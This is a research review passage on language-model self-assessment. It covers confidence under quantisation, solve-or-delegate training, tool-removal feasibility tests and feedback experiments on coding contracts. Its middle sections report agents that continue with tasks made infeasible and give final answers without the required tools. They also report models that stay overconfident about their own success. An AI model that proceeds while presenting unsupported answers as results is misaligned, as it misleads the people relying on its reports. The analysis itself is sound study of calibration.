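Models can detect some disturbances to their own processing. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed eight models' activations at one sentence of a text, either by adding noise or by applying dropout, which switches off some of the values. The models could pick out the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. However, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) cites earlier work in which eight models did no better than chance at reporting changes to their computation, although the changes could be read from their activations.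 Even the positive result falls short of self-assessment. A model can compare one disturbed sentence with the others, but rounded weights affect every sentence. Detecting a disturbance also doesn't reveal how many questions the model will now get wrong.

### Does precision change which subjects a model monitors well?

Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions with roughly 5-bit weights and with 16-bit weights. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and ranked four subject areas by the ratio meta-d′/d′. The ranking changed so much between the two versions that Cacioli concluded quantisation had restructured the model's self-monitoring.

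| Subject | Meta-d′/d′, 5-bit | Meta-d′/d′, 16-bit | AUROC, 5-bit | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts and literature | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science and technology | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

The result depends entirely on the disputed ratio, which Cacioli's signal-detection paper no longer uses for questions like these. AUROC ranks the subjects in the same order in both versions, as the quantisation study points out. Cacioli reports a rank correlation of 0.00 between the two sets of ratios, though the published values give −0.20. Four subjects are too few to make either figure reliable.

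The ratio also changed without any change in precision. With 5-bit weights, science went from the lowest ratio of the four subjects (0.788) in an earlier diagnosis to the highest on the new questions. Sampling noise could therefore explain much of the apparent restructuring. The AUROC results are steadier, but the top three subjects at 16 bits are only 0.012 apart, which is less than the sampling error. The AUROC results also don't show whether average confidence moved with accuracy.

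### Half-remembered and newly learned facts

*Bits or permutations?* suggests that two models with similar accuracy can differ in confidence depending on how they lost their ability. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies this possibility across several interventions: smaller scale, partial loss of memory, shortened reasoning, quantisation and answering from supplied evidence. Models with comparable accuracy often differed greatly in calibration. Partial or out-of-date memory produced much more overconfidence than complete ignorance or reasoning from evidence. Within some narrow ranges of damage, models stayed highly confident despite a substantial loss of ability.

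Familiarity is one plausible explanation. A model that has lost the date of a battle may still have many associations with the battle, and a model with such associations usually knows the answer. Complete ignorance is easier to recognise because the name itself is unfamiliar. Supplied evidence is also visible in the prompt, so the comparison involving it doesn't keep the cues in the prompt constant. If this explanation is right, confidence was least reliable where the prompt gave the least indication of what the model knew, as one would expect from a system that relies heavily on such cues. The study, however, attributes the pattern to how accessible and stable the model's internal knowledge is.

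*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reduced the number of video frames supplied with each question from 18 to 6, and confidence changed by less than 6%. The study treats this as a failure because the evidence fell by 67%. But confidence should follow accuracy, so it should hardly change when six frames are enough to answer a question.

Teaching a model new facts allows the opposite test. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on half of a set of questions and answers about invented events. Its accuracy on the whole set rose from 1.5% to 51.6%. In a separate prompt, they asked whether it knew the answer to each question. Nothing in pretraining distinguishes the two halves, so a general sense of which questions are hard would not help. They scored the replies with

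$$d'_{\text{type 2}}=z\bigl(P(\text{yes}\mid\text{right})\bigr)-z\bigl(P(\text{yes}\mid\text{wrong})\bigr)$$

where *z* is the same function as in the earlier formula for d′. The score was 0.23 before the model learned the facts and 0.20 afterwards. A score of 0.20 corresponds, for example, to saying "yes" to 54% of the questions it gets right and 46% of those it gets wrong. The model had learned the answers, but its reports barely distinguished them from the answers it had not learned.

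Park and colleagues then trained the model on ordinary trivia, using a method that tries random changes to the weights and favours those that produce correct answers and accurate reports. The score on the invented facts rose to 0.65. They conclude that the training connected the model's reports to its newly acquired knowledge.

Their other figures cast doubt on this conclusion. The model now answered 51.1% of the questions correctly, so saying "no" every time would have matched its results on 48.9% of them, and the published rate of agreement is 49.0%. Unless many replies were neither "yes" nor "no", the model must have said "no" to almost everything, and the score of 0.65 depends on very few "yes" replies.

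The model could also have relied on recognising a question without recalling its answer, because it had seen the exact questions in the trained half. Researchers could test this by training it on more invented questions without their answers. If it then claimed to know those answers too, its reports would reflect familiarity with the wording.

### Training a model to solve or delegate

Yang and colleagues studied a case where the intervention and the self-assessment are hard to separate, because training a model to assess itself can change the abilities it is assessing. They labelled each question by whether the original model could solve it, using the five-attempt rules described earlier. They then trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question or delegate it.

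After training, the researchers sampled five new answers to each test question, used them to update the labels, and scored the choices against the updated labels. Without this step, a model whose ability had collapsed could score well by describing its earlier ability.

The researchers compared four kinds of training. In three, the model learned to reproduce the correct choice with no explanation, after an explanation it had written itself, or after one written by a larger model. In the fourth, reinforcement learning, it wrote its own analysis and choice 16 times per question. Each choice earned +1 if it matched the original label and −1 if it didn't.

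Reinforcement learning can only improve choices that vary, and the untrained Qwen3 models nearly always chose to solve the question. Yang and colleagues therefore began training them on questions where the 16 choices differed. Without this stage, Qwen3-8B still chose to solve 484 of the 490 mathematics test questions, and it scored 0.49 instead of 0.77.

The table shows the results in mathematics. The first figure is macro F1, where 1 is perfect, and the figure in brackets is the share of the original accuracy that remained after training.

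| Model | Untrained | Choice alone | Own explanation | Larger model's explanation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 | 0.30 (2.1%) | 0.84 (96.6%) | 0.83 (92.8%) | 0.89 (101.9%) |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 | 0.28 (3.0%) | 0.78 (49.7%) | 0.79 (72.2%) | 0.89 (100.8%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 | 0.41 (13.3%) | 0.65 (95.0%) | 0.64 (96.4%) | 0.80 (100.7%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.76 (89.2%) | 0.66 (98.8%) | 0.68 (102.3%) | 0.77 (101.4%) |

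After training on the choice alone, OLMo2-7B could solve almost none of the questions, so it should have delegated nearly all of them, for a score of about 0.5. It scored 0.30, roughly what it would have got by following its old labels. Before training, it could solve about 64% of the questions. A model that still chose to solve those, but could now solve only 1% to 3% of all the questions, would score between 0.28 and 0.32.

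Qwen3-4B shows more directly the same failure of self-assessment to follow competence. As it trained on science questions, its accuracy collapsed, while its choices agreed more with the original labels and less with the updated ones. But the training rewarded it for reproducing the original labels, so this is weak evidence about how a model would respond to a loss of ability with another cause. Some of the lost ability may also have been hidden rather than erased, if the models had learned to reply with only a choice even when asked for a solution.

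### Choosing the right number of questions but the wrong ones

Training on the larger model's explanations did much less damage, but in one case the overall percentages made the model's self-knowledge look better than it was. Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics questions, close to the 81.8% that were within its ability. Only 79.0% of its individual choices were right. Of the 490 questions, it tried to solve about 53 that it should have delegated and delegated about 50 that it could have solved, so the two kinds of error almost cancelled in the total. Choosing to solve every question would have been right more often, 81.8% of the time, though it would have identified none of the questions to delegate. With reinforcement learning, 87.8% of the choices were right.

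Even with reinforcement learning, much of the score comes from cues in the questions. The test questions came from three collections, ranging from school word problems to a difficult competition. Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's choices of which questions to delegate within each collection. This kept the number of delegated questions in each collection the same but broke the link between the choices and individual questions. OLMo2-7B's score fell only from 0.886 to 0.833, and Qwen3-4B's from 0.801 to 0.705. Random choices would have scored about 0.46 for both, so most of the improvement over chance came from judging which collections were hard. Across six models, the real choices beat the shuffled ones by 3.4 to 9.6 percentage points. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but differences in difficulty within each collection could explain it.

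Another possible explanation is that the models solved the questions during the assessment, because they wrote an analysis before choosing. Yang and colleagues tested this by asking for the choice first. The score stayed at 0.80 for Qwen3-1.7B in mathematics and fell by 0.04 to 0.05 for two models in science. The written analysis helped a little at most, so the models probably weren't relying on it to work out the answer.

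### Transfer to science, mathematics and coding

The trained choices also carried over to other subjects, though not equally well in each direction. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.79 in mathematics after training only on science, almost the same as the 0.80 it reached after training on mathematics. After training only on mathematics, it scored 0.63 in science, compared with 0.67 after training on science. Qwen3-4B scored 0.78 in mathematics after training on science, but only 0.51 in science after training on mathematics, slightly below the versions trained on explanations.

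On Omni-MATH, a separate set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest group and 5.8% of the hardest. Its overall score was 0.67.

Coding was a larger change of task. Yang and colleagues tested the models on 722 Python problems without further training. Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 0.36 before self-assessment training to 0.64 after training on mathematics, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 0.41 to 0.63 after training on science. Before that training, the models had delegated at most two problems.

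The trained models still tried too many problems. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B chose to try 80% of a group of medium-difficulty problems and solved 32% of them in a single attempt. Part of this gap may come from its training, which taught it to predict whether it would succeed at least once in five attempts. These transfers also change the questions, so a good sense of which questions are generally difficult could account for much of the improvement.

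### A good score when ability hardly changes

Reinforcement learning barely changed the models' abilities, so it provides little evidence of whether their self-assessments track competence. Across eight tests in mathematics and coding, only 4.5% of the labels based on five attempts changed after training. Yang and colleagues estimate that randomness in the answers alone would change 5.4% of the labels if an unchanged model were measured again. They also compared success rates over 32 attempts per question before and after training and found reliable changes in only 32 of 4,848 comparisons, all in coding.

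The updated labels were therefore nearly the same as the old ones. A model that had learned a fixed rule for predicting its old labels would score almost as well as one that monitored its current ability. OLMo2-7B's score of 0.89 is good evidence that its choices matched its ability at the time, but weak evidence that they would follow a real change in that ability.

A stronger test would change the model's ability separately, after its self-assessment training. Researchers could train it to solve a kind of problem it used to fail, using only problems and solutions, then ask it again whether to solve or delegate new problems of that kind. If its self-assessments follow its competence, it should choose to solve more of the problems it has learned to handle, and its choices on other kinds should change little. Training a second copy for as long on problems that add no new ability would show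 whether further training alone makes the model more willing to try.

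## Changing the tools or giving feedback on failures

An agent's competence depends on its tools, time limit and other resources as well as on its model. With web search, code execution and access to a customer database, an agent can do jobs that the same model cannot do without them. If an agent loses its payment tool, it should lower its estimated chance of issuing a refund to near zero but leave its estimated chance of looking up an order unchanged.

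Removing a tool, like quantising a model, lowers competence without changing the task. The removal is far easier for the model to notice, because an agent normally receives a written list of its tools, while the prompt contains no information about the reduced precision of a model's weights. The agent may be able to adjust its self-assessment just by reading the list.

Feedback on failures gives the agent evidence about its competence without changing it. An agent that expects to succeed 90% of the time and then fails half its tasks should lower its estimates, ideally most for tasks like the ones it failed.

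### Removing a tool the task needs

Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, built impossible tasks automatically with a method called FeasiGen. It has four steps:

1. Take tasks from existing collections in which each task comes with a fixed set of tools. They started with 2,327 tasks from four collections.
2. Have several agents attempt each task, and record which tools the successful runs used. The agents here ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7.
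3. Find the tools that appear in every successful run. If one agent searched for an order and then issued a refund, and another looked up the customer and then issued a refund, only the refund tool counts as critical.
4. Remove the critical tools and give the task to the agent under test. Its instructions tell it to judge first whether the task is feasible with the tools available, then either go ahead or reply "STOP" and name what is missing.

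This produced 1,036 tasks meant to be infeasible. Two annotators checked 283 of them and confirmed that 94.7% of those were infeasible. In most of the other checked tasks that had a clear fault, a remaining tool could do the missing tool's job, such as a search engine in place of a dictionary.

The table gives each model's success rate on the original tasks and its rate of wrongful continuation, the share of infeasible tasks it went ahead with. Both are averages over the four collections.

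| Model | Success on original tasks | Wrongful continuation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.2% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.0% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

Continuing with an infeasible task used between 2.3 and 5 times as many tokens as stopping. The worst results came from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service with long conversations, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued on 99.1% of the infeasible tasks.

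These figures mean little without the rate of wrongful stopping on feasible tasks, because an agent that replied "STOP" to everything would have a wrongful continuation rate of zero. Cheng and colleagues don't report that rate. Their combined score for both kinds of task counts a wrongful stop as a failed task, without distinguishing it from other failures.

Two results suggest that wrongful stopping may have been common. The two models that continued least on infeasible tasks also completed the fewest feasible ones, as one would expect if they were quicker to stop on any task. The test set is also larger than the reported success rates would imply. A task could enter it only if all three original agents, including the one running on GPT-5.5, had completed it. API-Bank, one of the collections, has 209 tasks and contributed 184 infeasible ones, yet GPT-5.5's reported success rate there is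 45.9%, or about 96 tasks. If the reported rates come from runs with the "STOP" instruction and the original runs had no such instruction, wrongful stops could explain part of the gap. The gap could also come from repeated attempts, different marking or several infeasible versions of one task.

### A planner and an executor

Cheng and colleagues also had one model plan the work and another carry it out. Wrongful continuation fell to between 2.6% and 19.6%, depending on the pair. The choice of planner mattered most. With GPT-5.5 as planner, the rate stayed between 12.6% and 17.5% whichever model carried out the plan. With Qwen3.5-122B as planner, the rate fell to 4.1% in one pair and 2.6% in another, even though that model continued on 57.8% of infeasible tasks when working alone. The headline fall from 54.6% to 17.5% is not an average over models, but compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone with DeepSeek-V4-Pro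 carrying out GPT-5.5's plans.

The planner may have helped because it has to write down what a task requires before the executor calls a tool, which makes a gap in the tool list hard to miss. But the pairs attempted only infeasible tasks, so a planner that had become more reluctant to start any task would have produced the same figures. The combined score for the pairs doesn't settle this, because its success rate on feasible tasks comes from the executor working alone. That rate is only right for the pairs if the planner never stops a task that could have succeeded.

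### Answering without the missing tool

Cheng and colleagues report that models often "correctly completed" infeasible tasks, from 223 times for GPT-5.5 to 678 times for Qwen3.5-9B. In 91 of the 100 such cases they examined, the model had given a final answer without using any required tool. They suggest the models had memorised answers from public test collections.

The word "correctly" is doubtful, because each model's number of apparent successes in each collection equals the number of tasks on which it wrongly continued. Unless the models answered correctly every time they wrongly continued, which is hard to believe, the count includes wrong answers. The 91% is also less striking than it sounds, since the required tools were no longer available.

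Some of the answers may still have been right, since a model can often multiply two small numbers without a calculator. The annotators judged whether another tool could replace the missing one, not whether the model could manage without tools, and the instructions told agents not to fall back on their own knowledge. This is a problem for the whole test, because an agent that multiplied the numbers anyway would have disobeyed its instructions without misjudging what it could do.

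### What a model can do alone

Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, tried to separate what a model can do alone from what it needs a tool to do. Their test, KAware, has 1,076 tasks. In 310 of them, every part needs a tool, such as checking live prices. Another 398 need no tools, such as translation or summarising, although suitable tools are available. The other 368 have some parts that need a tool and some that don't.

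The study tested 18 models in two ways. In the "knowing" test, a model saw the task and the list of tools and marked each tool as essential or not. In the "acting" test, the model did the task, and the study recorded which tools it called. The score for a task is the number of tools in both the model's set and the correct set, divided by the number in either set. If a task needs no tools, the model scores 1 if it picks none and 0 if it picks any.

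| | Knowing: tool tasks | Knowing: mixed tasks | Knowing: no-tool tasks | Acting: no-tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark or call every tool | 100 | about 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B (instruct) | 98.7 | 53.4 | 8.0 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.4 | 53.9 | 24.4 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 98.4 | 61.8 | 44.7 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.0 | 85.5 | 68.1 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5 | 96.6 | 86.0 | 94.2 | 58.5 |

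The first row shows what a model would score if it treated every listed tool as essential. Several models did little better, so their near-perfect scores on tool tasks are weak evidence that they could recognise their limits. GPT-5 is a clear exception. It correctly identified 94% of the no-tool tasks, but Li and colleagues also used GPT-5 to help construct the test, which may have favoured it.

Even GPT-5 called a tool on about 41% of the tasks that needed none. This gap between knowing and acting isn't necessarily a failure of self-assessment. Someone who can add up a bill may still use a calculator, and the acting test didn't penalize unnecessary tool calls.

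### Self-knowledge or reading the tool list?

In FeasiGen and KAware, the correct answer is the same for every model. FeasiGen takes it from the runs of three agents, and KAware from a list of six criteria, such as whether a tool supplies live data or changes something in the outside world. A system that understood tools and tasks well but had no information about itself could get a perfect score on both. These tests measure whether an agent notices that it lacks something the task plainly requires, which is closer to careful reading than to self-knowledge. This skill is still worth measuring, and many agents are bad at it.

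A test of self-knowledge has to score each model against its own results. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small models attempt every question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model if it failed at least once. This rule is strict because a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. They then offered each model a calculator for arithmetic or a search tool for factual questions, and checked whether it called the tool when it needed to.

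The models' decisions about whether to call a tool did not match their need for it on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the factual questions. By the published counts, never calling the tool would have produced fewer mismatches in seven of the eight combinations of model and subject. The most extreme case was Qwen3-8B, which needed the calculator on 14.5% of the arithmetic problems but chose wrongly on 41.7%, mostly because it called the calculator for sums it always got right unaided.

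The models' hidden states contained better information about when to call a tool than their choices did. Using a simple classifier trained on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B to decide when to call the calculator cut the mismatch on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%. On factual questions the cut was smaller, from 30.5% to 19.9%. Long sums look hard, but the wording of a factual question reveals less about its difficulty, so the classifier probably relied partly on the difficulty of the question rather than the state of the model.

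Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, removed the tool list and all mention of tools from the prompt, then asked seven models whether they knew the answer or needed help. They compared the replies with how well each model did unaided. On a task of describing people and things named in real chat logs, GPT-5.5 sometimes reported needing help when it didn't, and sometimes reported knowing the answer when it needed help. Small networks trained on the hidden states of six open models generally predicted whether a model needed help more accurately than the model's own reports did.

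Wu and colleagues also distinguish needing help from benefiting from a tool. Whether a model needs help depends on the model and the question, but whether a web search will help also depends on what the search returns and how the model uses it. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the description task without searching, 0.86 when it had to search every time, and 0.85 when it could choose. Taking the better result for each question, with or without a forced search, would have given 0.94. That figure relies on hindsight, so no model could be expected to reach it, but GPT-5.5's own choices gained nothing over not searching at all.

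The same set-up could test tracking more directly. Researchers could ask a model to estimate its chance of success on each question with and without the tool, then compare the difference between the two estimates with the difference in measured success. Running this test on two models that need the tool for different questions would help to rule out the possibility that the estimates reflect only careful reading. Both models would see the same questions and tool list, so these alone could not explain the result if each model expected the tool to help most on the questions where it did help that model.

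### Nine contracts with feedback

An agent that misjudges its abilities might still learn from its failures. Barkan and colleagues tested this in the second of three experiments. In the first, the test on 1,140 Python tasks described earlier, every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. Overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose within the Claude family, but not within the Llama and GPT families. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

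In the second experiment, a model was offered nine work contracts for Python tasks, one at a time. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code, was told whether the code had passed, and gained or lost a dollar. The prompt included everything that had happened so far.

Barkan and colleagues arranged the contracts so that half were within the model's ability, using 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each of the nine contracts could be of either kind, which gives 2⁹, or 512, possible sequences. Each model worked through all of them, with the tasks drawn at random. Two models released later received slightly altered task sets to keep the same balance.

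Always accepting or always declining contracts would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline contracts, and by the fifth it was accepting about half, the share a perfect judge would accept. Its profit had also risen by then. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable.

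### More caution or better judgement

These models made more money mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their discrimination, measured by AUROC, improved only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's did not improve at all, so the higher earnings are weak evidence that the models had learned what they could do.

Since half the contracts are solvable, the average profit per contract in dollars is

$$\text{profit}=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[P(\text{accept}\mid\text{solvable})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{unsolvable})\bigr]$$

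Suppose a model receives 100 contracts and is more confident about some than others:

| Stated confidence | Solvable | Unsolvable |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30 | 10 |
| 80% | 15 | 20 |
| 65% | 5 | 20 |

If it accepts whenever its confidence is above 50%, it accepts everything and earns nothing. If it accepts only at 95%, it wins 30 dollars and loses 10, for a profit of 20. Its AUROC is 0.74 in both cases, because raising the threshold for accepting doesn't change its confidence in each task. With better judgement it could earn up to 50 dollars.

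Caution is profitable only if the model can already tell, to some extent, which tasks it can solve. A model that accepted half the contracts at random would win 25 dollars and lose 25. Sonnet 3.5's profit therefore shows that it had some of this information, but it seems to have had it before the feedback arrived, and the feedback taught it to act on what it knew.

It is also unclear how much of the new caution came from experience. The models read in their instructions that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident and should be more judicious". A model could become choosier by following this advice without learning anything about its own abilities. Repeating the experiment without that sentence, or with false reports of success and failure, would show how much the results affected the models' choices.

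The models' stated confidence fell less than their acceptance rates. Every model kept predicting success more than half the time, despite failing half the tasks. Barkan and colleagues found that the decisions were still consistent with the stated probabilities if the models were assumed to be loss-averse. For each model, they identified the confidence level above which it accepted contracts, and this threshold predicted nearly all of its decisions. A cautious model with a high threshold will decline many more contracts after a small drop in confidence.

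The choice of tasks limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. All the models had solved every task labelled solvable and failed every task labelled unsolvable, so a model could do well by recognising which tasks are generally hard. The selection left out the other 676 tasks, including all those that only some models could solve, where self-knowledge would help most.

### Confidence during a long task

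In the third experiment, models worked on longer tasks and got feedback from the task itself. Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in open-source software that an agent must fix. After each tool call, the model estimated its chance of succeeding. They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, and two in each group used reasoning.

Contrary to expectation, most models' estimates didn't improve as the models learned more about each problem. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better after submitting their work than at the first step. The Sonnet models' discrimination rose early and then fell below where it started, because their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would solve, then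 slowly on tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent running on the same model made the estimates. It read the work so far but could not run any code. The table shows its estimates after a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the steps.

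| Model | True success | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

Here confidence fell during the task, which brought most of the averages closer to the actual success rates. But for two of the three models, discrimination didn't improve. Claude Opus 4.5 went from clearly overconfident to somewhat underconfident, and it lost slightly more confidence on runs that succeeded than on runs that failed. An operator who cancelled jobs when its confidence dropped would have cancelled jobs that were going to succeed as well as ones that were going to fail. With 100 tasks, the AUROC figures are uncertain by more than 0.1 either way, so Gemini's improvement may not be real.

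Confidence rose in Barkan's Claude models but fell in this one. The models and tasks differ, and so does the model's role. A model reporting on its own work may become biased toward its approach in a way a reviewer does not, particularly when the reviewer's instructions suggest looking for signs of confusion.

Kaddour and colleagues separated caution from judgement more explicitly by asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs in the finished code before giving its estimate. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered confidence by 11 to 12 percentage points on both failed and successful tasks, so the agent became more cautious about good and bad code alike. Confidence fell by 16 points on failed tasks and 8 on successful ones for Claude Opus 4.5, and by 18 and 5 for Gemini 3 Pro. These larger drops on failed tasks would suggest better judgement, but the difference between failed and successful tasks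 was not statistically significant for either model.

Training on the final result is a stronger form of feedback. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to state its chance of eventually succeeding at every step. On ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. AUROC over the first three steps rose by only 0.05 to 0.10, so most of the visible improvement was in the level of confidence. Long runs also tended to fail, which made run length an easy shortcut for predicting the result. In two of three environments, the number of steps taken and the length of the output predicted success better than the trained confidence did.

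Hathidara then compared different attempts at the same task. The task's difficulty is the same in every attempt, so the agent can predict which ones will fail only from how each attempt is going. The trained agent could tell from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less able to tell which attempts at a given task would fail. *Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly finds that early readings of uncertainty measures cannot predict failure in long research tasks.

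## Self-models and learned expectations

An agent trained on the results of its own attempts can learn which tasks it usually fails but gain no information about how well it is currently working. Both kinds of knowledge produce sensible confidence levels, so they are easy to confuse.

A self-model is information inside a system about its own present abilities or behaviour that the system uses when it assesses itself. If researchers can read a model's chance of success from its hidden states but the model doesn't use that information in its reports, the information is not a self-model. A learned expectation is a belief about what the system can do that comes from training data or training feedback, not from its present state. It may be accurate, as the history-and-law rule was before the model lost its knowledge of history.

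*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) is mainly about models' statements on consciousness, but it offers a useful test of whether a report depends on the model's state. A report passes if it would have been different had the state been different and the prompt the same. Reports based on a self-model pass for whatever states the self-model covers, while those based on a learned expectation fail even when they happen to be right. One confidence figure can draw on both a self-model and a learned expectation.

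### Why tracking does not separate them

A system that has read thousands of test results for language models might predict its own success by estimating how a typical model with its tools would do. Another system might base its confidence only on an internal signal of how strongly it remembers the relevant facts or method.

| Change | True success | Confidence from general expectations | Confidence from the memory signal |
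|---|---|---|---|
| From history questions to law questions | 90% → 30% | 90% → 30% | 90% → 30% |
| Long multiplication, calculator removed | 95% → 20% | 95% → 20% | 95% → 95% |
| History questions, after hidden retraining | 90% → 50% | 90% → 90% | 90% → 50% |

The system with general expectations never uses information about its own state. It lowers its confidence on law questions because models tend to do badly on them, and it lowers its confidence on multiplication problems based on the tool list.

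The memory signal is a real self-model, and it reflects the lost history. But the system still retains the method of long multiplication perfectly, so the signal stays high even though small errors make most of the answers wrong.

A tester who ran only the first two comparisons would attribute self-knowledge to the wrong system. Only the hidden retraining distinguishes the two systems, because nothing in the prompt reveals it. Self-assessments that track visible changes are therefore weak evidence that a system has a self-model, and a single failure to track a change is weak evidence that it lacks one.

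Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have a partial self-model. Fortune (2025) reported that developers at Cognition, an AI company, found that the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave very precise figures. When they enabled a limit of a million tokens but capped actual use at 200,000, the model stopped taking shortcuts. Its behavior evidently depended on some estimate of the remaining budget. That estimate could have come from a count of the text so far or from an expectation about how long such limits usually are.

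### Text about earlier models, and about people

Most of the text about language models in a model's training data describes older models. If many articles from 2024 say that language models cannot multiply large numbers, a 2026 model that can may underrate its ability to do so. If self-assessments rely on such text, models should underrate themselves mostly on tasks where earlier models were well known to fail, and more so when models improve faster.

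Training on text about AI can affect how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of writing about AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and a weaker effect remained after later training. The study measured behavior, so applying the result to models' beliefs about their own ability is an inference.

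A model can also apply the wrong description to itself. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that every model tested except GLM could name its own family. A model that mistakes itself for another could apply expectations about the other model's abilities to itself.

Models don't consistently underrate themselves. Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested on coding was overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but its success rate was 10.3%. Selecting problems with high estimates favors those the model overestimated, so this gap probably exaggerates its overconfidence on conjectures in general. Still, a model that underrated itself because it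 had read about weaker predecessors would be unlikely to have found 100 research problems it expected to solve.

Results for vision-language models, which take images as well as text, are more mixed. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, asked models to predict their accuracy on kinds of visual task before trying any evaluation questions. Of 26 open models, 23 overestimated their accuracy, with an average prediction of 84% against an actual 72%. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 underestimated theirs by 12 and 18 points, respectively. Out-of-date text could explain why strong models underestimate themselves, but so could a shared habit of answering "about 80%", which is too high for weak models and too low for strong ones.

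If models base their self-assessments on text about people, they should make a different error and overestimate how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the true duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times, often because they gave human-scale times for work that took seconds. A model can't observe its own speed, which depends partly on hardware and network delays, so it has to base its estimate on other information. Human durations can't fully explain the errors, because two smaller open models tended to guess too low.

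### Training feedback and past results

Models' disclaimers come mostly from tuning. Šekrst counted phrases in the training data of two families of open models. "As an AI language model" never appears in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, an older pretraining collection. It appears 0.28 times per billion tokens in a newer collection and about 2,664 times in the sample dialogues used for tuning. "I don't have access", a claim about ability, appears about 100 times per billion tokens in the newer collection and 729 times in the dialogues.

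If a model learns disclaimers this way, they should depend more on a request's format and wording than on what the model can do. For example, an agent with a working search tool might say it cannot look anything up. Šekrst found a large effect of format in a tuned OLMo 2 model, which spoke as an AI in 33.8% of replies when prompts had the usual chat markers and in 5.2% when they didn't. This model has only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to format.

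Feedback can also raise confidence. In their survey, Liu and colleagues attribute overconfidence partly to RLHF and partly to training data that rarely includes failure or uncertainty. Whether confidence rises or falls, the predicted error is a fairly uniform shift, which would damage calibration more than discrimination.

Training can shift a model's self-assessment without mentioning any task the model will face. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who felt incapable. They trained matching versions on reactions from someone who felt capable. The two versions got about the same number of factual questions right when they had to answer. When "I don't know" was an option, the "incapable" version chose it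 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" version on questions that both could answer.

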